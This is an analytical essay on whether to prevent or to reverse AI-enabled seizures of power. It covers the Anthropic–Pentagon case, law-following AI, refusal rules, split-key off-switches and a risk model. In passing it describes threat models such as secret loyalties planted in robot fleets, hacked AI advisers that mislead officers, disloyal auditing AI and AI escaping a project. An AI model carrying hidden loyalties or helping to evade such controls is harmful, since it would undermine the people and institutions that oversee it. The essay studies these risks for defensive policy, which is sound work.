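The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, is not binding. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that the one-page document creates no legal duties or penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The wording is weak even for a voluntary text. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that vets foreign investment in the United States, notes that the signatories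 "believe" each company "should" do these things. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly. Agreements that CFIUS negotiates, by contrast, must by law be verifiable and enforceable.

The accord removed no existing safeguard, so it is poor evidence on whether leaders dismantle strong ones. It is better evidence of how little protection leaders may accept in the first place, even after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies. The dangers it lists are cyber, biological and chemical threats and models that gain unauthorized access to systems, but not misuse by a company's own executives or by the government that signed it.

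The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department bears more directly on power grabs because it concerns limits on what a government may do with AI. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that the company's terms prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and two days later it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

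Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts have reached opposite results under them. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that in August a district court found the exclusion unlawful under one statute, which applies only if the supplier has a bad motive. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority held that this second law requires no bad motive, and that the department had reasonably worried about loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. They relied instead on the company's ability to build restrictions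 into Claude that stopped it from doing tasks the department considered authorised.

The case is still open. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

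Forethought's point about contracts held only narrowly here. The department could not change Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic kept them. But the department could drop Anthropic as a supplier, and the terms do not bind officials who use another company's model under an "any lawful use" clause. The ruling also creates a problem for the prevention programme, which aims to make military AI refuse unlawful orders. If the majority's reasoning stands, a supplier's power to make its model refuse can be a legal ground for excluding that supplier. Still, refusal did not ruin Anthropic. The ruling leaves it free to sell to other federal agencies, and in November its shares briefly valued it at 2 trillion dollars. The department had to defend its decision publicly in two courts and lost in one.

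All of these limits were voluntary or contractual. Forethought expects laws to be harder to establish than company policies but also harder to remove, so the events of 2026 show fragility in the kind of limit one would expect to be most fragile.

### Why recovery might be the better investment

Weak safeguards are as much a reason to look for stronger ones as to prepare for failure, so the case for reversal needs a further argument. Wildavsky provided its general form in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they have appeared and recovering from them. A society that faces many possible dangers, and cannot tell which will become real, wastes most of what it spends on preventing each one, and may still be harmed by one that nobody foresaw. Knowledge, wealth and organisation,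 by contrast, are useful against almost any danger. Wildavsky still thought anticipation sensible when people understand a danger well and have good reason to expect it.

People can list the main routes to an AI-enabled power grab, but they cannot predict which company, ministry or technical flaw a plotter would use, or when. Yet every route ends with a ruler who needs electricity, working payments and some means of coercion. A strike by power station workers would threaten him whether he hacked the army, bought it or commanded it lawfully. A preventive safeguard usually guards only one route, so a country might get more protection for the same money by preparing to withhold what every usurper will need.

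Narayanan and Kapoor apply the general argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would make resilience the central aim of policy on AI risks, and they oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, partly because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. The measures they propose include protecting whistleblowers and a free press. They focus more on accidents, misuse and social harms than on coups. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to notice and correct mistakes.

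A society can learn from its mistakes only if it survives them, and advocates of prevention doubt that a country would get a second chance after someone used advanced AI to seize power. Wildavsky's argument is therefore persuasive only if the reversal window stays open long enough for people to use it. If it does, his case is strong, because people trying to reverse a seizure know who took power and how, while those trying to prevent it had to guess.

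### What reversal capacity consists of

To undo a seizure of power, people have to learn that it has happened, know whom to obey instead, refuse to fight or work for the usurper, have AI that can compete with the usurper's, and act together. A country can prepare for each of these.

People resisting a coup need independent information, and this need is easy to underrate. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by making their success look inevitable. In its example, plotters hack the AI system that most of an army's officers use for advice, and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support. The officers don't resist because each believes that nobody else will. The defence is to have newspapers, military channels and AI advisers that do not share a supplier or a network. Storing copies of the electoral roll, laws and court records abroad would make it harder for a new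 regime to rewrite them.

Officials who refuse the usurper's orders also need someone whose orders they may follow. In the opening scenario, the legislature was dissolved and its leaders were soon arrested. The legislature could have settled beforehand who would replace missing members, where they would meet, and whose signature the central bank and embassies should accept. This is mostly legal drafting and costs very little compared with auditing a frontier model. Without these arrangements, the opposition may spend the reversal window arguing about who leads it, and foreign governments will not know whom to recognise.

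There must also be forces that can refuse to cooperate. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises Amodei's worry that with autonomous weapons there may be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Refusal is not always enough. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. If a small robot force holds the capital, soldiers who stay in their barracks will not remove it. Somebody has to be able to confront it or cut off its power, repairs and software updates, so a country needs people in maintenance and logistics as well as in the infantry.

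With capable AI of its own, the opposition could plan, check official claims and protect its communications against a ruler who also has excellent AI. If AI that is good at strategy could not safely be made public, Forethought would give it to all political parties, and even to foreign governments. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, has suggested more direct ways to give people an opening to act when an AI system itself keeps a regime in place. People could add random noise to the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They could also restart it at intervals so that it loses control for a time, or its designers could build it to wear out.

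These proposals are theoretical, and Formation Research limits them to AI of roughly human ability. A system that could redesign itself might repair the damage or remove the restart. Noise would also make the system worse at everything else it does, which would be a serious problem if it ran the hospitals. Someone outside the ruler's control would also need access to it.

People need ways to coordinate because refusing is dangerous for the first few and much safer for the ten-thousandth. Suppose the ruler can detain 200 people a day. He could end a strike by 200 engineers in a day, but a strike by 20,000 could last 100 days. If AI surveillance and robot police let him detain 2,000 a day, the larger strike would last only ten. People will join only if they expect many others to join, so they need a network that the ruler cannot switch off. They also need a signal that everyone recognises,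 such as the forcible closure of the legislature, so that nobody has to go first.

### Whether a ruler could dismantle this too

The objection to safeguards also applies to everything on that list. A leader who can scrap an approval rule can also have friends buy the broadcasters, force generals who might oppose him to retire, and cut the budget for an emergency network. He would have good reason to do all this before seizing power.

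One reason to invest in reversal is that its safeguards tend to depend on more people than preventive ones do. A ruler may be able to abolish an approval rule with a single decree, but he would have to replace the engineers at several hundred power stations plant by plant, while he still needs the electricity. Purges on that scale take time and give everyone else warning. Archives and allies abroad are largely beyond his reach.

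But the fragility argument is about whether protections are dispersed or concentrated, which only loosely matches whether they prevent a power grab or reverse it. An army that buys its AI from three suppliers has a dispersed preventive safeguard, while a resistance that relies on one satellite network, or on one court to name the lawful successor, could quickly lose its means of reversal. The argument therefore supports reversal less firmly than it first appears to. It most clearly supports avoiding any protection that one person can switch off, which is close to Ball's balance of power.

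Rival AI may be the easiest component to remove. Leicht points out that AI depends on large, centralised infrastructure and the goodwill of governments. A state that controls chips and software can use its best AI to watch for competing projects and decide who else may have powerful systems. Early modern rulers could not use printing presses in a comparable way to stop other people from printing.

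People's ability to refuse orders can disappear without any ruler attacking it. Each time a ministry, a power company or a regiment automates to save money, it loses some of the people who could have refused. This can erode the country's capacity to reverse a seizure of power even if nobody votes to give that capacity up. To preserve it, a government would have to keep paying engineers and soldiers whom machines could replace for less, in case of a crisis that may never come.

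## Measures that serve both aims, and measures that force a choice

The third position gives priority to measures that both lower the chance of a seizure and keep it reversible. The idea is that few governments will keep paying soldiers and engineers whom machines could replace just in case a crisis comes, but they may be more willing if the same people also make the crisis less likely.

The general argument comes from *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), which describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The first money spent on any layer buys the cheapest improvements and later money buys less, so a large budget does most good when it is spread over all three. A small budget may do more good in one layer.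 A layer where little can be done can also be skipped. The damage from a large asteroid impact would be global almost immediately, which leaves little room for response, so it is better to work on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

Advocates of prevention think an AI-enabled power grab is like the asteroid, because there would be too little time to reverse it. If they are wrong, the case for spreading effort applies to power grabs too. But that case only partly supports the third position. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that one activity can help at several stages, but think most help mainly at one. Their model also leaves out how layers affect one another, though they mention that traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment. Such interactions matter more with power grabs, because a usurper takes over the defences he has got past and can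 use them against his opponents.

### Three measures that work before and after a seizure

If three companies had supplied the robots in the opening scenario, someone who planted a secret loyalty in one company's machines before a seizure would control only a third of them. Forethought adds that the manufacturers must also use AI from different developers, both to design the robots and to pilot them, or one developer could corrupt all three fleets. After a seizure, the ruler would need repairs and software updates from all three companies, and any of them could refuse.

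But a third of the force may still be enough for a coup. Davidson's estimate that a tenth might be enough assumed that the other machines would do nothing in a constitutional crisis, and a cautious army might well design its machines to do that. Having several suppliers therefore prevents a seizure only if other machines or soldiers would act against the corrupted ones. It also does little to stop a head of government who lawfully commands all three fleets, unless the machines refuse his order. The court ruling against Anthropic suggests he could drop a supplier in advance for building machines that might refuse.

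Giving legislatures and courts access to frontier AI helps both to prevent a seizure of power and to reverse one. Before a seizure, legislators could use it to work through a thousand-page emergency bill overnight, and judges could use it to keep up with a government whose own AI works fast. After a seizure, scattered legislators could use it to draft orders, check the ruler's claims and plan their return. Forethought thinks trusted outsiders should have the same access as the head of state and the AI company's executives. It also warns that sharing a model achieves little if a few people control most of the computing power needed to get its best performance.

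The later benefit disappears if the legislature's AI runs in a data centre the ruler controls, because he can close the legislature's accounts on the first night of a power grab. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn of the same problem in disasters generally, and advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. A legislature would need a copy of the model on hardware beyond the ruler's reach, perhaps in an allied country. But each extra copy increases the risk of theft, and a copy that nobody updates will fall behind the ruler's AI.

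If human soldiers and police keep their domestic security roles, an order to clear the legislature has to go through people who may refuse it. After a seizure, the ruler still depends on them, and they have the training and weapons to act against him. A seizure is still possible, since human soldiers have carried out every military coup so far, but a plotter has to recruit them and risks exposure each time he tries.

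This measure will probably cost more as robots get cheaper. Forethought cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about 18 dollars an hour, which could fall below one dollar with mass production. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, are also wary of keeping AI agents out of government work altogether, because citizens would miss out on better services, foreign governments might not show the same restraint, and officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI. These are good reasons to let AI into a tax office or an army at war, but they apply less to riot police, since foreign rivals gain little when a country's riot police are human.

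The rule would need careful wording. Forethought's version would still let autonomous weapons operate at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, and a ruler could claim that foreigners were directing the protesters. Forethought also insists that regulators judge a machine by what it can do and ignore its official purpose. A thousand warehouse robots in the capital could matter as much as a thousand military ones if somebody could quickly convert them.

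Of the three measures, keeping human soldiers protects most dependably after a seizure of power, because a ruler needs time to replace a police force but can cancel a contract or an account in an hour.

### Law-following AI under a usurper

Some safeguards work well before a seizure of power but help whoever gets past them. AI that follows the law is the clearest example. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require the government's AI agents, systems that can do an expert's computer work, to refuse illegal orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, explains that the proposal builds on the established law of agency, under which a person who acts for someone else must still obey the law. Human officials also have reason to fear prosecution, but AI systems do not, so their makers have to build the restraint in.

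Robots built this way would refuse to clear the chamber on the night of the seizure. Suppose the ruler succeeds anyway, with a few hundred human supporters. Six months later, he has appointed new judges, and an assembly he picked has banned opposition meetings. The same robots now break up those meetings because the law requires it.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law "in a republic" has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, and certainly more than values chosen by an AI company, but they do not claim that law is always legitimate. They reason that American laws need broad agreement among elected representatives and that independent courts can strike laws down. A usurper removes both conditions. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) similarly limit their proposal for checks and balances around AI, because such checks require a system of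 government that can distribute power.

A usurper may not need new laws to prosecute opponents. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that if automation makes enforcement nearly perfect, rules that officials rarely enforce could have effects legislators never intended. A ruler could have AI check every opponent's taxes, building permits and parking history, and prosecute each breach. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the related point that laws written for people may not cover conduct that is harmless when a human does it but harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

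One remedy is to have the AI follow the constitution as it stood before the seizure. Its developers would give it a dated copy, including the rules for passing and amending laws. It would treat a new law as binding only if the authorized bodies had passed it under those rules, and would otherwise keep to the last valid version. The workshop proceedings report a related suggestion that AI systems could owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, to the general public or even to "the Constitution".

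Somebody would still have to interpret the text. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the AI predict how a court would rule, ignoring the possibility of bribing judges or obtaining a pardon. The AI could also ignore judges appointed after a seizure of power. But someone would have to declare that a seizure had taken place, and whoever had that authority would become very powerful. Forethought warns that if advanced AI deferred completely to a committee on the meaning of the law, the committee could stage a coup itself. Today, an army would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of the legislature, but AI trained to defer to that court would not. Forethought suggests having AI predict what the committee would say if its members were acting in good faith, though it admits that this is less well defined. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that randomly chosen panels of judges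 hear disputes about the law that governs AI. This protects against one rogue judge, but not against a ruler who has appointed most of the judges.

A fixed constitution is also a poor defence against an executive coup, because the leader may follow the prescribed procedure at every step, winning elections, filling court vacancies and amending the constitution with the required majority. The American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether government AI could lawfully refuse to follow one.

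An AI system could also make the opposite error and reject a legitimate government, because such governments sometimes begin by breaking the old rules. The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, allowed amendments only if every state legislature agreed, but the present Constitution took effect once conventions in nine of the 13 states had ratified it. An AI system tied to the Articles would have had to treat George Washington's government as unlawful. A country that has just removed a dictator may also want a new constitution, which its AI might refuse to recognise.

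The remedy therefore works best against an abrupt military coup, which has an obvious date and plainly breaks the rules. Even then, it lasts only until the usurper retrains or replaces the AI, so it needs strong protection against tampering.

### AI that refuses to help either side

Developers could instead train AI to refuse to help with any seizure of power, even if it is legal. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models does something like this. Claude must never help anyone trying to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. It should also refuse to help with less drastic illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved act openly. The constitution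 says that laws might change for the worse, and that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them.

That goes further than following the law, and partly addresses the problem of a usurper who writes his own laws. But the document covers Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialised models that do not fully fit it. The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are less specific about coups. They rule out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes.

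Suppose the legislature's surviving members ask an AI system to help them retake the capital. They want to know which roads the ruler's robots guard, which officers might change sides and how to occupy the broadcaster before dawn. Anthropic's rule does not forbid helping them, because restoring a lawful government is not an illegitimate seizure of power, but the AI would have difficulty recognising that this is what they are doing. The legislators are working in secret against the people who hold office, and no court will review what they do, so they would fail at least the test of openness. Plotters also routinely claim to be saving the constitution. Anthropic tells Claude to suspect manipulation if it becomes persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power would be good. That is sensible advice, but it would also make Claude wary of a truthful plea from the legislators.

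If AI systems refuse to help either side, the ruler benefits. He already holds the capital, so most of his requests look like ordinary administration, such as staff rotas, tax collection and traffic control. His opponents need help that would look suspicious.

One way round this is to decide beforehand how a lawful government in exile would prove its identity. The legislature could issue cryptographic keys to its members and their designated successors, and AI systems would accept a request signed with enough of these keys. But the ruler could arrest the members and force them to sign, or a faction could use the keys to make its own coup look lawful.

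A more modest remedy is that AI could help anyone check facts, draft legal arguments, protect private communications and organise a peaceful strike, but refuse to help anyone use force. Such help would be hard to turn into a coup, and it covers much of what a resistance needs. However, the opposition would have to plan any armed action without AI, against a ruler who may have an unrestricted model. This still seems the better compromise, because a mistaken judgement about who is lawful would do far less damage.

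### Who can turn the machines off

Forethought suggests that autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch that humans control, hard-coded so that it works even if the AI's training has gone wrong. With such a switch, the speaker of the legislature in the opening scenario could have stopped the robots at the chamber door. But if the head of government had held it, he could have shut down any unit that refused his orders, and later any robots the opposition captured.

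Control over computer chips could create the same problem on a larger scale. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that chips could run only AI agents that a private or public body had certified as law-following. This would make it harder to build an obedient AI workforce in secret. After a power grab, though, the certifying body might answer to the ruler, who could leave the opposition without AI agents by withdrawing their certificates.

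The usual remedy is to divide the key. Suppose five people, including the speaker, the chief justice and the leader of the opposition, each hold a part, and any three can shut the robots down. A ruler who wants to keep his robots running must then stop three of the five from acting. If any two can shut them down, he must stop four, which is harder, but two corrupt or frightened holders could then disarm the country during a war. With five holders, the number needed to use the switch and the number a ruler must stop always add up to six, so raising one lowers the other. Adding holders makes it possible to raise both, but it also gives a foreign intelligence service more people to target.

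With any such switch, arresting the holders helps the ruler. An expiry date would make him need their cooperation instead, because the robots would stop after, say, 30 days unless three of the five holders renewed their authorisation. If he arrested three holders, only two would be left to sign, and he would lose his robots at the end of the month.

He could still threaten the holders' families, and engineers loyal to him would have up to 30 days to remove the timer. If they can disable it in a week, it adds little to an ordinary switch. A shorter period gives them less time but makes the army more fragile, since an enemy who killed three holders in wartime would only have to wait for the timer to run out. Expiry dates are therefore easier to justify for police robots in the capital than for air defence.

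### One secure project or several

A government could bring all frontier AI development into one closely guarded project. According to Forethought, such a project could spend more on safety because it would have no domestic rivals to race against, and its better security would make it harder for foreign spies to steal the models or for the AI systems to escape. If the main danger is that an outsider steals advanced AI and uses it to take power, one secure project is a strong preventive safeguard.

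A single AI project gives much less protection against its own leaders or the head of state they answer to. Nobody outside the project would understand the latest methods well enough to check its models for secret loyalties. If the project audited itself, its auditing AI might be disloyal too. The army and the ministries would all rely on one developer, so a single hidden flaw could affect every system they used. After a seizure of power, opponents could not turn to a rival developer for AI of similar strength.

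Centralisation therefore reduces the risk from thieves, raises the risk from insiders and makes a seizure by either harder to reverse. Even someone who cares only about prevention has reason to hesitate. A single project appeals mainly to people who fear foreign theft, reckless competition or misaligned AI much more than they fear their own government.

If a country centralises anyway, Forethought would limit the damage by using a public-private partnership instead of nationalisation and letting several organisations sell access to the models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project. Having several sellers would help in ordinary times, but if they all relied on the project's computers, a ruler could cut them off with one order. Storing copies of the models abroad would solve that problem but bring back the risk of theft.

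Forethought's example of shared international control is the 1943 Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. An ally with a similar veto over the use of frontier AI could obstruct a usurper whom nobody at home could stop. But the two governments dropped the consent requirement in 1948, when Britain was in a weak position to insist on it. A veto would be stronger if the ally also supplied something the AI project needed, such as chips.

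### A force strong enough to restore the legislature

Strikes and court rulings may not remove a ruler whose robots hold the capital, so a country might want an armed force outside his command that could confront them. But a force strong enough to defeat the people holding the capital is probably strong enough to take it. Even a small force could be dangerous, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. Its commander could turn it against an elected government if he decided that government was illegitimate.

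Dividing the force, as with the off-switch, is a better remedy than shrinking it, because a force small enough to be harmless would also be useless. Suppose it takes about 1,000 robots or soldiers to capture the capital from the garrison, and five regions each command 400. Any three regions together could take the capital, but one or two could not. A regional commander who wanted to seize power would have to recruit two others, while the country could still restore its legislature if two of the five stood aside. If those two joined the usurper instead, their 800 would strengthen the garrison, and the other three regions' 1,200 would probably be too few to retake the capital.

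But three regions need time to agree and to move their forces, and the ruler can use that time to offer one region money, arrest another's commander and cut communications among all three. If the regions disagree about who is the lawful government, the result may be civil war, which many citizens would consider worse than the regime. The regions could reduce these risks by agreeing in advance to act only on a signed request from the legislature or its named successors, though this would also make those successors the ruler's first targets.

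It is safer to rely as far as possible on people who can deny the ruler what he needs but can't rule in his place. Power engineers and maintenance crews can stop charging and repairing the robots, but they can't govern the country that way. Once the robots stop, someone still has to enter the ministries and protect the legislators when they return. Ordinary police and soldiers could do this if the country has kept them in domestic roles, and they would need far less strength than a force built to defeat the robots.

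## Comparing prevention and reversal in one calculation

Both sides of the dispute make claims about how often people try to seize power, how often safeguards stop them, and how often a country recovers when safeguards fail. A small model that combines these rates shows which disagreements affect whether prevention or reversibility should come first. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

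Let a be the chance that somebody attempts an AI-enabled power grab over some period, say the next 30 years. Let f be the chance that safeguards fail, so that the attempt becomes a seizure. Let r be the chance that the country then reverses the seizure before entrenchment. L is the loss if the new regime becomes permanent, and T is the loss if it is only temporary. Then:

expected loss = a × f × [(1 − r) × L + r × T]

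Preventive safeguards lower f, and reversal capacity raises r.

### When only permanent loss counts

People who care most about the distant future will think T is tiny compared with L. If T is close to zero, the expected loss is about a × f × (1 − r) × L. Lowering f by one percentage point saves a × 0.01 × (1 − r) × L, and raising r by one point saves a × f × 0.01 × L. Lowering f therefore saves more exactly when 1 − r exceeds f, which means reversal fails more often than safeguards do.

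Suppose a is 0.1 and f is 0.5. The table compares a country that could rarely reverse a seizure with one that usually could.

| | r = 0.1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of permanent loss | 4.5% | 1% |
| Chance after halving f to 0.25 | 2.25% | 0.5% |
| Value of r that would achieve the same | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Reduction from one point off f | 0.09 points | 0.02 points |
| Reduction from one point on r | 0.05 points | 0.05 points |

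In the first country, cutting f by 25 points does as much good as raising r by 45 points. In the second, raising r by ten points matches the same cut in f. The countries differ because preventing a seizure averts a permanent loss only if the country would have failed to reverse it. The first country would fail to reverse nine seizures in ten, and the second would fail to reverse two in ten.

If safeguards almost always fail, raising r by a point can help more than lowering f by a point, even when reversal is difficult. For example, if f is 0.95 and r is 0.3, then 1 − r is 0.7, which is less than f, so raising r helps more.

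Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a similar product for human extinction, multiplying the chances that a threat gets past each of their three layers of defence. They recommend asking which chance can be halved the most times, because halving any of them halves the whole risk. In the first country, cutting f from 50% to 25% has the same effect as cutting the failure rate of reversal from 90% to 45%. They add that a chance close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. Advocates of prevention can argue that reversal's chance of failure is that high once machines have replaced everyone who might strike, and advocates of reversal can argue the same about safeguards that a determined leader controls.

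### What a lasting point costs

So far we have assumed that lowering f by a point (prevention) costs the same as raising r by a point (reversal). In the first country, lowering f by a point does 1.8 times as much good as raising r by a point, so prevention is the better investment as long as it costs less than 1.8 times as much. In the second country, prevention is the better investment only if it costs less than 40% as much as reversal.

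A safeguard also has to be in force on the day of the attempt, perhaps many years after the country paid for it. If the two kinds of measure cost the same in the first country and the reversal measures are certain to last, prevention is the better buy only when its safeguards have at least a 56% chance of lasting. If the reversal measures have a 70% chance of lasting, the safeguards need only a 39% chance.

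Irreversibility therefore favours prevention only if a lasting point of prevention takes about as much effort as a lasting point of reversal. The fragility argument is that the two take different amounts of effort. Both sides could accept the formula and all the values in the table and still disagree, because one expects an approval rule to survive ten years of pressure and the other expects it to disappear in two.

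### Whether reversal capacity deters attempts

If a country could easily remove a usurper, potential usurpers may decide that a seizure isn't worth trying. Reversal capacity would then lower *a* as well as raise *r*.

Suppose a plotter wants only lasting power, and would lose half as much by failing as he would gain by succeeding. He will try if his chance of lasting success, f × (1 − r), is above one in three. In the first country it is 45%, so he tries. The country could deter him by raising r from 10% to 34% or by cutting f from 50% to 37%. Prevention again needs a much smaller change, 13 percentage points rather than 24. Deterrence therefore makes both kinds of measure more valuable, and does not by itself favour reversal.

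Whether prevention or reversal is the better deterrent could depend on the plotter. Someone who would be delighted with five years in power gains from a seizure even if the country later reverses it, so a safeguard that blocks the seizure deters him more. Someone who expects to lose only his job if the plot fails, but to get a life sentence after a few years of illegal rule, will worry more about the country's capacity to reverse a seizure.

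Deterrence also has side effects. Reversal capacity deters a leader only if he knows about it, and then he can try to dismantle it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that blaming people for creating catastrophic risks discourages them from doing so, but also gives them a reason to hide the risks. A ruler who has seized power and expects to die in prison if he loses office will fight harder to keep it, so a threat that lowers a may also lower r. An offer of safe exile would make him easier to remove but would encourage the next plotter.

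Confidence in reversal could even make it easier to seize power. A legislature that believes it can undo any mistake may inspect the robots less carefully before buying them, which would raise f.

### The harm a temporary regime does

Setting T to zero leaves out the many deaths that even a short-lived regime can cause. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years, from 1975 to early 1979, and well over a million people died.

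When T counts, a point off f is worth more than a point on r if

f + r < 1 / (1 − T/L)

When T is zero, the right-hand side is 1, which gives the earlier rule. As T grows, the right-hand side rises and prevention is the better choice in more cases. In the country where r is 0.8, f and r add up to 1.3. Raising r by a point does more good there than lowering f by a point, as long as temporary rule does less than about 23% as much harm as permanent rule. Above that, lowering f does more good, even though the country would reverse four seizures in five.

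Whether T/L reaches 23% depends largely on whose losses count. If L includes everyone who might live over the next million years, four years of terror are a tiny fraction of it. If L includes only people now alive, permanent rule means perhaps 60 more years of dictatorship, and a ruler may do much of his killing early, while removing rivals. T could then easily be a quarter of L. People who discount the distant future therefore have a separate reason to put prevention first, one that does not depend on lock-in.

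Reversal capacity can also reduce T by ending the regime sooner. Suppose T is 20% of L in the same country. If better preparation halved T, the expected loss would fall from 1.8% of L to 1.4%, the same reduction as adding ten points to r. But a violent reversal can increase T, because if removing the ruler takes a civil war, T includes the deaths in that war.

### When safeguards and reversal fail together

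Some power grabs are much better prepared than others, and the advantages that help a plotter past the safeguards may also keep him in power. Imagine that half of all attempts are strong, with f at 0.9 and r at 0.02, and the other half are weak, with f at 0.1 and r at 0.9. An analyst who knew only the averages would put f at 0.5 and r at 0.46, and would calculate the chance of permanent loss after an attempt as 0.5 × 0.54, or 27%. The true figure is much higher:

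½ × (0.9 × 0.98) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.45

The analyst mistakenly averages r over all attempts, but r should be the chance of reversal after a successful seizure. Safeguards stop most weak attempts, so nine out of ten successful seizures are strong ones, and r for successful seizures is only about 0.11. A country that has easily defeated several amateurish plots may therefore badly overestimate its ability to recover from a competent one.

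This mostly raises the stakes and does not greatly strengthen the case for prevention, even though reversal now looks almost hopeless. If a measure lowers f by a percentage point for both kinds of attempt, half of that improvement goes to weak grabs, which the country would nearly always have reversed anyway. Raising r by a point for both kinds does almost as much good, so prevention's advantage per point shrinks from a factor of 1.8 to less than 1.1. Stopping every weak grab would reduce the chance of permanent loss by only half a percentage point, because about 99% of that chance comes from strong grabs. A measure of either kind therefore does little good unless it works against strong grabs.

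The most likely common cause is automation of the security forces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that automation weakens both their freedom to refuse orders and their power to overthrow a government. A single purchase of robots can therefore raise f during a seizure of power and lower r in the months that follow.

A patient leader is another common cause, since he may dismantle the safeguards and the means of recovery alike before he acts.

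Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call conditions that weaken several layers of defence at once "risk factors", and recommend addressing them directly. In the example, if keeping human police reduced the share of strong grabs from a half to a quarter, the chance of permanent loss after an attempt would fall from 45% to 23%, even with f and r unchanged within each kind of grab. This is a better argument for the third position than the fact that one measure can serve two purposes. But nobody has data on how often safeguards and reversal would fail together in an AI-enabled power grab, so the size of the effect is a guess.

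### Self-protection and self-insurance

Economists have studied a similar choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways people can reduce a risk themselves instead of paying an insurer to bear it. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, illustrates both. *Self-protection* lowers the probability of a loss, as stronger locks do for burglary, while *self-insurance* lowers the size of the loss, as sprinklers do for fire. Some precautions do both, such as good brakes, which make an accident less likely and less severe.

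Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance reduces its size. If the loss is the seizure of power itself, preventive safeguards are self-protection, and the capacity to reverse a seizure is self-insurance because it makes a seizure less harmful on average. Human police do both, much as good brakes make a crash less likely and less severe. For someone who cares only about permanent dictatorship, safeguards and reversal capacity are both self-protection, since they lower the probability of that outcome without changing how bad it would be.

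Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, sets out Ehrlich and Becker's standard model. A person with wealth w may lose an amount ℓ. He spends e on self-protection, and the probability of the loss, p(e), falls as he spends more. He chooses e to maximise

p(e) × u(w − e − ℓ) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e)

where u measures how much he values the wealth he ends up with. He pays e whatever happens. If the loss occurs despite his precautions, he is worse off than if he had spent nothing.

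Courbage and colleagues report that more cautious people buy more self-insurance, which helps when the bad outcome occurs. They may buy less self-protection, however, because spending on it makes the worst case slightly worse. In one simple version of the model, greater caution increases spending on self-protection only if the probability of loss is below one half.

The result for self-insurance assumes that it works, so it does not establish that a cautious country should prefer reversal. Courbage and colleagues explain that if self-insurance may fail, a cautious person might buy less of it too, because he could pay for it and still suffer the full loss, and he cannot be sure that it works until the loss happens. Reversal capacity is unreliable in the same way. A legislature can rehearse meeting in exile, but it cannot find out whether the power engineers will strike until a real seizure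 happens.

The money spent on either kind of measure is trivial compared with the harm of a permanent dictatorship, so the fear of wasting it should not weigh much. But the theory shows that dread of the worst outcome is not by itself a reason to choose prevention, because the choice depends on how much each measure changes the odds.

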